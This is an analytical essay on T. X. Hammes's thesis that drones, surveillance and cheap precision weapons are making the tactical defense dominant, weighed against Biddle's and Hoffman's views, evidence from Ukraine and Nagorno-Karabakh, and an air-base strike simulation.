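# T. X. Hammes on the rising dominance of the tactical and operational defense

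## Hammes's claim and the history behind it

T. X. Hammes is a retired US Marine colonel and military theorist who argues that conventional war is entering a period that favors defenders. Satellites and drones now watch the battlefield almost constantly, and cheap guided weapons can hit much of what they find. Defenders can stay put, hide, and shoot at an army that exposes itself by advancing. Hammes concludes that conquest is becoming very difficult, and that the United States will struggle to send forces overseas as it used to and is buying the wrong weapons.

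Hammes spent 30 years in the Marine Corps, where he commanded an infantry battalion, an intelligence battalion and the Corps's chemical and biological response force. He served in Somalia and Iraq, and trained insurgents in places not named in his official biography. He holds an Oxford doctorate in modern history. Since 2009 he has worked at the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), part of the National Defense University in Washington, though he does not write on the government's behalf.

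### From cheap weapons to a dominant defense

Hammes's thesis began as an argument about cost. In *The Future of Warfare* (2014), he contrasted "small, many, and smart" weapons with "few and exquisite" platforms. "Exquisite" is defense jargon for very capable, very costly and scarce. The US Air Force had planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters but stopped at 187 because of the price. Meanwhile, in 2003, a hobbyist's model aircraft made of balsa and plywood flew itself from Newfoundland to Ireland on less than a gallon of fuel. Hammes wrote that such aircraft needed only a payload to become precision weapons.

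Hammes wanted cheap drones partly for attack, to swarm over an enemy's airfields and wreck the aircraft on the ground, so his argument for them did not favor defenders. His favorite precedent is the decline of the battleship. Navies spent heavily on battleships between the world wars, but by mid-1942 carrier aircraft had reduced them to gun platforms and anti-aircraft escorts. This is a good example of the many beating the few, but it doesn't show that defense wins, because carriers were superb weapons of attack.

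Hammes first made his claim about the defense in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), a paper for the Cato Institute. He suggested that drone swarms might bring back the conditions of 1863 to 1917, when anyone in range who moved above ground could be killed cheaply, and he asked the Pentagon to test this with rigorous experiments. He was equally tentative about the balance between offense and defense in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (2016), an article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. In *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020), he still wrote only that such weapons "may come to dominate" wars between great powers.

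A year later, Hammes dropped the hedge from his title, *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021). He restored it with a question mark in *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense?*, his chapter in a 2024 book on the lessons of Ukraine. *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense* (2025), published in *ATHENA*, the review of Greece's national defence college, has no question mark, but it opens by placing the truth somewhere between the two extremes. Two of his lecture slide decks, SMA's *The Changing Character of Warfare* (July 2025), a briefing on defending the Baltic states, and National Defense University's *The Changing Character of Warfare* (2026), state flatly that defense dominates on land and in the air. Slides leave little room for qualification, so the *ATHENA* article is a better guide to what Hammes would defend in detail.

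Hammes told the Atlantic Council, in *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), that the war in Ukraine had confirmed the general trend and that the speed of adaptation had surprised him. Ukrainian carpenters, for example, were building wooden drones that flew 750 kilometers on outboard motors. Yet in the *ATHENA* article he warns against applying the war's lessons broadly, because most of the troops on both sides fight with twentieth-century equipment. He looks instead at the small part of each army that uses long-range precision weapons, drones and digital command, and treats it as a sign of where war is going. His claim is therefore a forecast that the war as a whole can neither prove nor disprove.

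### What dominance means

Soldiers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the fighting itself, the operational level links battles into a campaign, and the strategic level uses campaigns to reach political aims. Hammes counts any actual use of force as tactical, including the long-range bombing that air forces call strategic. His claim is mainly about the tactical level. He writes in *ATHENA* that even when the tactical defense dominates, planners should try to be on the offensive at the operational and strategic levels.

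Political scientists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how hard it is at a given time to attack successfully compared with defending. Robert Jervis gave the classic definition in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Offense has the advantage if a state finds it easier to destroy its neighbor's army and take land than to protect its own, and defense has the advantage if the reverse is true.

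Hammes defines offense and defense dominance by the resources that attacking and defending require. *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021), which a Taiwanese army journal reprinted in 2022, opens by saying that under offense dominance "battle requires much greater resources to defend than attack", and that defense dominance reverses this. The *ATHENA* version is stricter, since defense dominance there means that an attacker either cannot seize enemy territory or can do so only with exorbitant losses. Neither definition gives a numerical threshold, so people can disagree about whether a real war fits. If an army gains a few villages a month but loses a dreadful number of men, the case fits Hammes's definition, yet a critic can still say that the attacker is advancing.

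Hammes distinguishes offense dominance from the temporary advantage of striking first. Whoever strikes first chooses the time and place, and often does well for a while. Offense dominance would be an edge that the attacker could keep using for the whole war. Most first strikes have not provided one, because the attack reached its culminating point (the moment when an advancing force has spent too much strength to go on) before it reached its strategic goal. Even a temporary advantage can matter, since a side that jams enemy air defenses for an hour can do great damage from the air in that time. But leaders who mistake a temporary advantage for offense dominance start wars that they expect to be short. Hammes gives the US Civil War and the First World War as examples.

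Hammes draws on the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that war is more likely when the tactical offense dominates, because conquest then looks easy, and who listed ten reasons why leaders become readier to fight. Hammes infers that aggression becomes less likely when defense dominates, because an attacker's chance of success falls. This inference is weaker than he makes it sound, because Van Evera's argument depends on what leaders believe, and a dominant defense deters only governments that know about it. By Hammes's own account, the defense dominated in 1914 and the generals had not noticed. He partly concedes the point when he warns, in the same article, that a mistaken faith in striking first in space or cyberspace could itself make a crisis escalate.

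Hammes's 2021 article limits the claim to war between major powers. It excludes fights between states and insurgents, which Hammes thinks follow different rules. *ATHENA* widens the scope slightly to conventional war between states with modern systems, so small states can benefit too. The claim applies only when both sides are modern. Hammes says Azerbaijan beat Armenia in 2020 because it attacked with up-to-date weapons and ideas, while Armenia defended with those of the last century. This exception is fair, but it lets supporters explain away almost any successful attack by calling the defender outdated.

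### Castles, trenches and tanks

Hammes sees the advantage shifting back and forth between offense and defense for centuries. His 2021 article starts with castles, which let defense dominate much of the medieval period because they were slow and expensive to take. Cannon eventually changed that, but a ruler first needed an economy that could make them and a state that could pay for and supply the army around them.

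Hammes dates the next long defensive period from the late US Civil War to near the end of the First World War. Rifled muskets and better artillery started it. By 1914 armies had magazine-fed rifles, machine guns and rapid-fire artillery, which Hammes credits together for the deadlock on the Western Front. Any unit that moved above ground soon drew fire. Armies dug trench systems that could hold against much larger forces, and commanders who had ignored the lessons of the Crimean, Boer and Russo-Japanese wars repeatedly sent men across no-man's-land. The shift to defense also required factories to produce the weapons in bulk, governments to conscript and pay for mass armies, and soldiers to learn to dig.

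Geography also mattered. Hammes notes that in Russia and the Middle East the offense stayed dominant through the same war, with much the same weapons, because armies had room to move outside the range of fixed positions. The defense dominated where troops were dense enough to cover the ground. This dependence on troop density bears directly on any modern front where drones stand in for missing infantry.

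New tactics began to restore movement in 1918, when the Germans put light machine guns and mortars to use in new ways. Armor and aircraft came next, but the change was incomplete when the war ended. It took the years between the wars to train the engineers and operators, find the money and build up the will for mechanized war. By 1940 the offense dominated on land, and Hammes holds that it has generally done so in conventional war ever since. (Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who has studied the same battles, gives more of the credit to how armies fight than to their equipment.)

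Hammes insists throughout that technology alone never caused these swings. His 2025 slides list economic, political, social and technical causes and label the technical ones the least important, yet the rest of the briefing is mostly about ranges, payloads and prices. The modern half of his argument says much less about conscription, factories and public finance than his history would lead one to expect. His best modern example is Ukraine's wooden drones, which he contrasted for the Atlantic Council with an American "iron triangle" of contractors, Congress and the Pentagon that keeps old programs alive. He also says that each country's politics and economy will decide how fast it adopts the new methods. His theory therefore implies that the same weapons could favor defense in one war and have little effect in another.

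### Why movement has become dangerous

The 2026 slides describe the mechanism in two steps: "If you produce a signature, you will be seen" and "If you are seen, you can be hit." A signature is anything a sensor can detect, such as heat, movement, a radar reflection or a radio signal.

Private companies now sell much of the surveillance data that only superpowers could once collect. Hammes cites Capella Space and HawkEye 360. Capella's radar satellites take pictures through cloud and darkness at a resolution of 50 centimeters and return to the same spot five times a day. HawkEye's satellites were due by 2023 to locate a radio transmitter to within three kilometers every 20 minutes. That is far too coarse for aiming a weapon, but it narrows the area a drone has to search. By early 2023, Ukraine had as many as 500 drones in the air for a routine operation.

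Both sides can buy these sensors, but the thesis rests on the attacker being easier to detect. An attacker who wants ground must leave cover, gather troops and vehicles in assembly areas, and often move them through a few roads or crossings, all of which creates signatures. A defender can stay in a prepared position, watch through cameras, microphones and radio receivers that emit nothing, communicate over fiber-optic cable, and emit only when it opens fire. With remote-controlled weapons, the crew need not be near the launcher when the enemy fires back.

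Longer range changes how armies concentrate force. Armies used to mass men and guns at the decisive point. If weapons reach far enough, defenders can stay scattered over a wide area and still aim all their fire at one spot. Hammes thinks it reasonable to expect that a brigade of a few thousand soldiers will face hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions each time it attacks. These are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive on it. The attacker still picks the time and place, but can no longer count on surprise.

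The weapons are cheap enough for a defender to use on single vehicles or even single soldiers. According to the 2026 slides, a homemade first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through its camera, costs $500 to $1,000, and one M1 tank costs as much as 11,000 of them. Large numbers overwhelm defenses and make reliability less important; Hammes remarked in 2014 that a swarm may succeed even if half of it fails. Precision lets a small warhead do the job of a barrage, especially against fuel or ammunition, which the drone only has to set off. The weapons' range extends the danger behind the front. Ukraine's FP-1, which has a plywood frame, costs $55,000 and flies 1,600 kilometers.

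In 2016 Hammes thought autonomy was what made the rest so dangerous. A drone that finds its own way and recognizes its own target needs no radio link, so jamming the link achieves nothing. It also needs no pilot, so the number of trained pilots no longer limits how many drones can fly at once. And it can wait for hours until the right target appears. The war in Ukraine has supported the first point. Jamming proved one of the best defenses against drones, and both armies responded by building drones that depend less and less on an outside signal. But according to the 2026 slides, the FP-2, a heavier Ukrainian drone with a 200-kilometer range, attacks only fixed targets by itself. A person still steers it against moving targets, which the theory needs it to hit. Smaller drones have got further. The slides report a 70 percent hit rate over 1,000 live missions for the Bumblebee, which locks on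 from 1.6 kilometers.

Hammes also looks to AI-assisted command systems to turn thousands of sightings into orders before the targets move. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from satellites, drones, radars and ordinary phones into one picture, runs on almost any device and reaches units through Starlink. In *ATHENA* he wrote that, of the two sides, only Ukraine had such a system. He considers these systems as important a condition of defense dominance as surveillance and cheap precision weapons. Because an enemy can attack them, he advises forces in his slides to prepare to fight disconnected.

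Hammes's argument is vulnerable to improvements in sensors. In *ATHENA* he says that finders will have a huge advantage over hiders, but his defender relies on hiding. These claims are consistent only if a unit that keeps still among trees and buildings is much harder to find than one that moves. If sensors become good enough to pick out dug-in troops and parked launchers, the same cheap weapons will work for the attacker. He also exempts pure strike missions from the rule that attackers must move, so an army that fires missiles from its own hidden launchers has all the defender's advantages. The mechanism he describes therefore makes only taking and holding ground harder.

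### From the battle to the campaign

Hammes's extension of the claim to the operational level goes back to an observation he made in 2016. He wrote that a clever enemy could fly drones over the combat troops to attack the fuel and water trucks behind them, which are easy to recognize and hard to protect. Ports, depots and airfields are vulnerable for the same reasons. He was then thinking largely of insurgents attacking American supply lines. In a war between states, such attacks would undermine the classic offensive campaign, in which an army breaks the enemy's line and then sends fuel, ammunition and fresh units through the gap. If drones can reach all of that traffic, the army may be unable to exploit its tactical success.

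His figures for the depth of the danger have grown. In July 2025 he put the "dead zone" along a front at 15 to 30 kilometers. The 2026 slides show a no-go zone of 30 to 40 kilometers, drone attacks on supply traffic as far back as 200 kilometers, and long-range strikes out to about 2,000.

The operational claim is the least developed part of the thesis. Hammes argues the tactical case at length, but the operational one mostly in bullet points. The defender's trucks and depots are as easy to recognize as the attacker's. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his advice to stay on the offensive at the operational level, unless an army no longer has to advance to be on the offensive. He may have in mind something like Ukraine's approach, in which troops hold their line while drones attack the oil industry deep inside Russia.

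## Land warfare: does technology stop attackers, or do skill and deep defenses?

Hammes (2023) made his main case about land warfare in *Game-changers*, an Atlantic Council brief from April 2023, a little over a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He argued that Ukraine had greatly strengthened its defense by combining a command system that connected everyone, near-constant surveillance, and large numbers of precise weapons.

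Ukraine's command system came first. Russia opened the invasion with a cyberattack on ViaSat, the satellite service that carried much of Ukraine's military communications. Within days Ukraine was replacing it with thousands of Starlink terminals, which are about the size of a pizza box and hard to jam. Ukrainian programmers then wrote software that linked soldiers, civilians and guns. Anyone who saw a Russian vehicle could report it by phone, and artillery commanders could see the target and decide at once whether to fire. People called this "Uber for artillery". About 40 commercial satellites passed over the war each day. Drones supplied most of the close-up views, though a quadcopter lasted only three missions on average.

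Precision was still scarce. The United States had sent Ukraine over a million 155-millimeter shells, of which only 5,000 were guided Excalibur rounds. Hammes thought these few had done damage far out of proportion to their number, and that cheap drones would soon make precision common. He concluded that the combination could give the tactical defense an advantage, "perhaps even dominance". (Maxar, whose satellite images he discusses, helped pay for the brief, as did Elbit Systems of America and SAIC.)

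### How many soldiers does it take to guard a tank?

Hammes makes his most concrete argument in reply to the military analyst Rob Lee. Russia lost many tanks to portable missiles in 2022, and Lee argued that proper combined arms would have protected them. Combined arms means using tanks, infantry and artillery together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Here, infantry would have walked ahead of the tanks and to their sides to clear out the missile crews.

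Hammes replied that the missiles now reach too far for infantry to screen the tanks. The British-Swedish NLAW has a range of 800 meters, so infantry would have to hold a circular perimeter of about 5,000 meters around the tanks to keep NLAW crews out of range. The American Javelin reaches 4,000 meters, which expands the perimeter to about 25,000. With one soldier every five meters, a spacing chosen here only for illustration, the screen would take about 1,000 soldiers against the NLAW and 5,000 against the Javelin. The area to search would grow from about 2 square kilometers to 50.

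The calculation overstates the problem. A Javelin crew has to see the tank, so the infantry need to clear only the places with a line of sight to it, and artillery or smoke can deal with some of those. Tanks with friendly troops on either side don't need infantry all the way around them. But drones have since made Hammes's point much stronger. The homemade drones in his 2026 slides fly 10 kilometers, which would mean a perimeter of 63 kilometers, and their pilots can fly them from a cellar. Infantry can't screen tanks against that, so the attacker has to jam the drones, shoot them down or kill the crews from a distance.

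### Biddle's case for force employment

Stephen Biddle of Columbia University thinks that Hammes and others have mistaken an old pattern for a new one. In *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, Biddle (2022) argued that since at least 1917, force employment, the tactics and operational methods with which an army uses its weapons, has predicted results better than the weapons themselves. A good defense has hidden and protected forward positions, more positions far behind them, and a reserve. An attacker who takes the first line has lost men and time, and faces another line while the reserve moves to close the gap. Skilled attackers with superior numbers can still take ground from such a defense, but only slowly and with heavy losses.

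Biddle's history contradicts Hammes's account, in which the offense has generally dominated on land since 1940. On Biddle's reading, there was no such period of offensive dominance for drones to end. Deep defenses stopped massed tanks at Kursk in 1943 and in Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, and Iraq's deep defenses stopped Iran at Basra in 1987. The famous quick victories, such as France in 1940, Sinai in 1967 and Kuwait in 1991, came against defenders who lacked depth, reserves, training or the will to fight.

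In the first year of the war in Ukraine, some attacks broke through and others stalled. Russia took over 110,000 square kilometers in less than a month, against undermanned defenses in the north and unprepared ones in the south. That September, Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in under two weeks. Russia had left thin lines there, with weaker troops and little behind them. It had put its better units into deep positions at Kherson, where the Ukrainians made little progress for over a month. Both sides had drones and guided missiles throughout, so the presence of those weapons can't explain why the Kharkiv front collapsed and the Kherson front held.

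This is Biddle's best argument, but it proves less than he wants. Even if new weapons made every attack twice as hard, thin lines would still fall more easily than deep ones. The comparison between Kharkiv and Kherson shows that force employment matters a great deal, but not whether attacking has become harder on both kinds of front than it was in 1944.

Biddle took up that question in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay that names Hammes among those who see "a genuine military revolution" in Ukraine. He gave his main numbers in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a short version for *Military Times*. In a year and a half, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, which was possible only because factories kept delivering new ones.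 Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and hardly anyone then called the tank obsolete.

Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. He estimates that Ukraine's guns and the drones spotting for them caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year, and he attributes the lack of a sudden jump to adaptation. Troops spread out, dig in and hide, and the Russians learned to jam the satellite signals that guide American rockets.

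The tank figures are good evidence that heavy losses alone don't make a weapon obsolete, but they don't show whether the surviving tanks can still break through. The artillery estimate depends on the assumption that guns caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, and on the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's count of those casualties. The estimate of eight is also nearly three times the Second World War figure, which seems like more than a modest change. The data end in August 2023, before artillery stopped being the main killer, so Biddle's trend line leaves out most of what Hammes now discusses.

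### Hoffman's middle position

Frank Hoffman, a retired marine who works at the same institute as Hammes, agrees with him that the defender now has an edge on land. But in *American Defense Priorities After Ukraine*, a 2022 article for War on the Rocks, Hoffman doubted that "dominance" was the right word. He would place offense and defense on a continuum and keep "dominance" for the far ends, which wars rarely reach. His clearest example is nuclear weapons, which favor the offense because missile defenses are so poor.

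Hoffman also pointed out that many weapons help both attackers and defenders. A drone swarm can stop an armored column or destroy the air defenses in an attacker's way. He expected countermeasures to emerge, as they have against every earlier advantage.

Hoffman was harder on Biddle. He thought it unhelpful to compare Kharkiv with France in 1940 or Kuwait in 1991, because the scale and methods were so different. He also complained that Biddle ignored the growing resources that maneuver requires and made no allowance for future improvements in munitions. The first complaint is a little unfair, since Biddle used those campaigns to show what happens to weak defenses and did not say that Kharkiv was as large. The complaint about resources is stronger, because Biddle mostly asks whether an attacker can still break through, while Hammes defines dominance by the resources that attacking takes. An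 attack can succeed and still take far more resources than it used to, so both men may have a point.

Hammes responded differently to evidence drawn from whole armies. He treated their small modern part as the leading indicator of how war would change. He compared it with 1918, when German storm troops (assault infantry trained to slip past strongpoints) and British tanks made up a tiny share of their armies. Careful observers could still see that combining the two might restore movement to the battlefield.

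Hammes picked drones as his indicator in advance, which is harder than doing so in hindsight because many new weapons never amount to much. He was right that they would spread. His 2026 slides put the number of drones in Ukraine at over 10 million for the year. That figure is enough to establish how important drones have become, but not whether they help attackers or defenders.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, the 2023 offensive and Kursk

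The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh is the most difficult case for Hammes's argument, because Azerbaijan attacked with drones and won in less than two months. In the count he uses, Armenian forces lost 743 pieces of equipment. Azerbaijani drones certainly destroyed 563 of them, or 76 percent, and certainly did not destroy 39. The cause of the other 141 losses is unknown, so the drones' share could be as high as 95 percent.

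Hammes explains this by Armenia's outdated army. Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) expands on this explanation. The theater was only about 200 kilometers across, the Armenians were badly positioned and equipped, and Azerbaijan used its drones as part of a combined-arms force that could occupy the ground. The case supports Hoffman's view that the weapons themselves favor neither attack nor defense. It also narrows Hammes's claim, because drones can't favor the defense unless the defender has enough of them or enough protection against the attacker's.

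Ukraine's failed offensive in the summer of 2023 looks like much better evidence for Hammes, but it fits Biddle's theory just as well. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, Biddle argued that the Russians had by then built the kind of deep, prepared defense that had frustrated attackers for over a century. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed to ordinary causes (CNAS 2023), namely layered defenses, Russian counterattacks, poorly coordinated Ukrainian assaults and late Western deliveries. It concluded that the popular claim that drones make attack almost impossible needed qualifying.

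Scott Rutter and Matthew Paul, two US Army veterans of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, put more of the blame on surveillance. In *Why Mechanized Warfare Will Still Be Decisive in the Next Land War* (2026), they noted that the Russians could see the Ukrainians coming, which ruled out surprise. Where Ukrainian troops got through a line, they could not go farther because their ammunition and recovery vehicles were too far behind. The Russians had both deep defenses and good surveillance, so we can't tell from this battle which did more to stop the attack.

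The Kursk incursion of August 2024 raises the same problem in reverse. Ukrainian mechanized troops crossed the Russian border and advanced quickly. A month later Robert Rose wrote, in an essay that the Modern War Institute at West Point reprinted in its *Ukraine Papers* (2025), that Ukraine was bringing maneuver back. According to Rutter and Paul, the Ukrainians had found a weak point and briefly blinded Russian sensors and communications. Biddle's theory explains why the weak point mattered, and Hammes's explains why the Ukrainians needed to blind the sensors. Rutter and Paul treat the success as a rare exception and call mechanized warfare "conditional rather than obsolete", a conclusion both theorists could readily accept.

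### The front in 2025 and 2026

The fighting in Ukraine has fit Hammes's argument much better over the last two years. The Ukrainian site Vlasti.net summarized a mid-2026 report on the Russian advance by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Russian troops were moving 50 meters a day toward Kostiantynivka, 70 around Pokrovsk and 90 toward Sloviansk, slower than in any other major war of the past century.

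The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), which maps the front daily, found much the same. In July 2026, the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal reported that, by ISW's count, the Russian advance had slowed almost sixteenfold in a year. The advance sped up slightly in August, but Saunders (2026) judged in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* that the spring and summer offensive had failed to achieve operational maneuver. In October, Russia took 140 square kilometers and lost 167, according to ISW's figures in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026).

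Estimates of the territory gained in November differ. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite ISW for a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers. Viktor Kostenko (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, reported that Ukraine had regained 88 square kilometers. ISW counts ground that Russian troops control separately from ground they have only infiltrated, and a front like this one has a lot of infiltrated ground. Either way, the change is tiny for a month of fighting along the whole front.

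Hammes's slides put Russian casualties at 35,000 killed and wounded for March 2026 and 1.3 million for the war. CSIS's estimates are similar, with an average of over 30,000 a month in 2026 and a total above 1.4 million. CSIS also found that Russia was losing almost eight soldiers for every one Ukraine lost, up from two or three for most of the war. Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting high figures, counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November.

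Casualties per square kilometer can be used to measure defense dominance, but the result depends heavily on which area is counted. Yevgeny Legalov of Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe, reported in summer 2026 that Russia might be losing 290 men per square kilometer, 3.5 times the previous year's rate. ISW put the figure for July alone at 1,132, according to i24NEWS's *Russian forces make minimal gains despite record casualties, missile launches in July* (2026). In November, Russia lost about 350 men for each square kilometer it seized or consolidated, but about 3,400 for each square kilometer of net gain. The trend is clear enough, but none of these numbers deserves much weight on its own.

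Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, found that Russian monthly losses and territorial gains were negatively correlated from January 2025 to November 2026, meaning Russia tended to gain less ground in months when it had more casualties. We would expect the opposite if Russia gained a steady amount of ground per casualty. But losses rose over the period while gains shrank, and any two such trends are negatively correlated, so the correlation adds little to the raw figures.

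Hammes attributes 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* attributes 60 to 80 percent of all combat casualties in 2025 to them. Growing drone use may explain part of the gap, but the figures also cover different armies and were probably counted differently. More importantly, the Army article supports Hammes by saying that drones have left both sides unable to mass troops near the front for attacks by a battalion or more.

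Hammes puts the depth of the kill zone, the belt where almost anything that moves draws an attack, at 30 to 40 kilometers. This is his hardest figure to check. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, Édouard Maurin (2026), who fought near Pokrovsk with a volunteer platoon, recalls a contested zone of only 1 or 2 kilometers in January 2025, though it was widening fast. He was describing ground that neither side firmly held, which is much narrower than the area drones can reach. Still, the phrase "no-go zone" on Hammes's slide is too strong, because soldiers do go there on foot, in very small groups, and sometimes take it.

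### Do thin lines hold when drones are dense?

Hammes predicts a slow and bloody Russian advance. Biddle predicts the same if the Ukrainian defense is deep and has reserves. Their theories differ on whether a thin defense with plenty of working drones would hold. Biddle's history suggests that a capable attacker should break through it, as the Ukrainians broke through the Russian defense at Kharkiv. Hammes's theory implies that the drones can substitute for the missing infantry.

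| Case | Defender's line | Defender's drones and sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv, 2022 | Thin, few reserves | Working, but far fewer than later | Broke in under two weeks |
| Southern Ukraine, 2023 | Deep and layered | Working | Held |
| Kursk, 2024 | Weak point | Briefly blinded | Broke, for a time |
| Eastern Ukraine, 2025–26 | Small, scattered groups | Dense and working | Gave ground slowly |

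The last row supports Hammes, and Maurin's experience gives an example. Ukrainian commanders first put soldiers in a large, open, 80-meter trench whose position the Russians already knew. The first eight men from his unit were out of action in under a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six riflemen in two hidden holes held out for ten days against the same assault. A drone brought them ammunition and water, while other drones and artillery hit the Russians the riflemen had pinned down.

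Six men could not have done that without the support behind them. But the drones were equally available to the trench, which fell at once. The two positions differed in cover and concealment, which is force employment in Biddle's sense. This is one soldier's account of one tree line, and it lends some support to each theory.

Mathematical models of combat also give a reason to think that drones can make up for small numbers. Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War that, under steady aimed fire, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to the deadliness of its weapons. A garrison cut to a third of its size would therefore need weapons nine times as deadly to keep the same strength. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that drones instead follow a rule that the naval officer Wayne Hughes derived for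 ships firing missiles in salvos, under which a weaker force that spreads out and strikes first can destroy a stronger one.

An army needs to concentrate its forces to hold a position as well as to take one, and drones endanger concentrated forces in both cases, so Davis does not conclude that the defense wins. He advises attackers to suppress the enemy's drones first, gather quickly for the assault, and then scatter again.

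Ukraine did something close to this in 2026, in an offensive north of Sloviansk that it called Operation Vivaldi. According to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026), the Ukrainians spent months cutting off supplies to the Russian drone and electronic-warfare crews, whom Meduza calls the backbone of the defense. Small assault groups then moved in from three sides and advanced 10 to 15 kilometers. Meduza saw no sign of maneuver warfare in the operation. Russian troops have used similar methods near Dobropillia.

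Vivaldi is good evidence that drone crews, more than riflemen, were holding that line, since it gave way once the crews ran short of supplies. It is also evidence that an attacker can break such a defense, given a few months. Biddle could fairly reply that drone crews spread over many kilometers behind the infantry are a deep defense with different equipment. If we accept that, the theories become very hard to tell apart, because any thin line with enough drones behind it counts as deep.

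Biddle could also argue that Russia's attacks are a poor test of his theory, which says that a weak defense fails against skilled troops, because Russia's army has often not been skilled. A fair test would need a well-trained force, with good jamming and plenty of its own drones, attacking a thinly held line whose drones still worked. If the force broke through and kept going, that would count heavily against Hammes's argument, but if it stalled after 10 or 15 kilometers, as other attacks have, Biddle would have to give technology much more credit than he did in 2023.

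## Sea and air: do cheap missiles and drones make power projection too costly?

The United States fights most of its wars far from home, so it has to get ships, aircraft and supplies within reach of an enemy before it can fight. Strategists call this power projection. Hammes thinks it is becoming much more costly, because a country can now hit the ships and bases that support an American campaign without leaving its own territory.

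### Ships against the shore

In 2021 Hammes listed several advantages that land-based weapons have over a fleet. A missile launcher ashore can hide among buildings and trees, while a ship stands out on open water. A shore force can also store far more missiles than a ship can carry. If laser and microwave weapons prove effective, a shore force will have more electricity to run them, since a ship has only its own generators. Hammes quotes the saying, usually credited to Nelson, that "a ship's a fool to fight a fort", and adds that the range of the fort's weapons keeps growing.

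The defender's advantage is greatest at chokepoints, the narrow passages that ships can't avoid. Defenders can use cheaper, shorter-range missiles there, as well as smart mines, which Hammes describes as tethered torpedoes. He named Hormuz and Malacca as straits where control could determine which resources reach an enemy.

Hammes concedes that the defender's advantage shrinks with distance from land, because fewer land-based weapons can reach the fight. At some point the tactical advantage returns to the attacker, though he doesn't say how far out. He also thinks submarines will keep the offense ahead in the deep ocean, but not near chokepoints, where fixed sensors and underwater drones can find them. A navy's best remaining offensive move may be to mine the enemy's ports with small autonomous drones.

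Part of this argument fits badly in a theory of defense. Hammes relies on Wayne Hughes's salvo rule, under which the side that strikes first has the advantage, and he argues that shore batteries can add missiles to each salvo cheaply. That is a reason to own shore batteries and also to shoot first.

### Air bases

Hammes's argument about air power mostly concerns bases and support on the ground. Missiles already outrange most crewed aircraft, so he expects the side that can keep its aircraft supplied and repaired to win. Even the F-35B, which can land vertically, needs workshops that an enemy can easily find. In *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Hammes (2025) wrote that an F-35 will spend most of its time at poorly defended airfields. Russia launched 800 drones at Ukraine in one night in September 2025, and he assumes that China could at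 least match that. In *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense*, a RAND study, Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues (2025) agree that the defense of American air bases has not kept up with the threat.

His main evidence is a computer simulation in the Stimson Center's *Cratering Effects* (2024). Kelly Grieco and two colleagues modeled simultaneous Chinese missile attacks on American military runways in Japan, Guam and other Pacific islands. A fighter needs an undamaged strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide, and a tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight, needs one 7,000 feet by 147. In the simulation, China fires just enough missiles at each base to have a 90 percent chance of leaving no such strip. American crews repair each cut in a runway in eight hours, and China then hits the same place again, until it runs out of missiles or reachable targets.

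The team assumed that 95 percent of China's missiles work, that each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of stopping a missile, and that China always knows which runways have reopened. They then varied these assumptions.

| Scenario | Fighters grounded in Japan, at least | Tankers grounded in Japan, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.7 days | 33.3 days |
| Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance | 10.7 days | 33 days |
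| China can't see the damage | 8.7 days | 33.3 days |
| More bases, faster repairs and more missile defense together | 1 day | 2.7 days |

Better interception barely helps, because the defenders run out of interceptors within the first 24 hours. Guam and the other islands reopen to fighters in under two days and to tankers in four days, because few Chinese missiles can reach that far.

Hammes reports that China could close American and Japanese air bases for up to a month. The month-long closure applies only to tankers in Japan, and fighters would be flying again in under two weeks. Losing the tankers would still matter a great deal, because fighters from Okinawa can reach Taiwan without refueling but can't stay long. Hammes is right that the simulation behind these estimates leaves out China's drones, aircraft and ships.

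Deptula and Matisek (2026), in *Missiles Aren't Strategy*, object that only one side fights in the simulation. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, and Jahara Matisek, an Air Force pilot, want the United States to bomb the launchers instead of waiting to repair the runways. They point out that Russia has attacked Ukraine's airfields for four years, with hit rates of around 20 percent, and has not permanently closed any of them.

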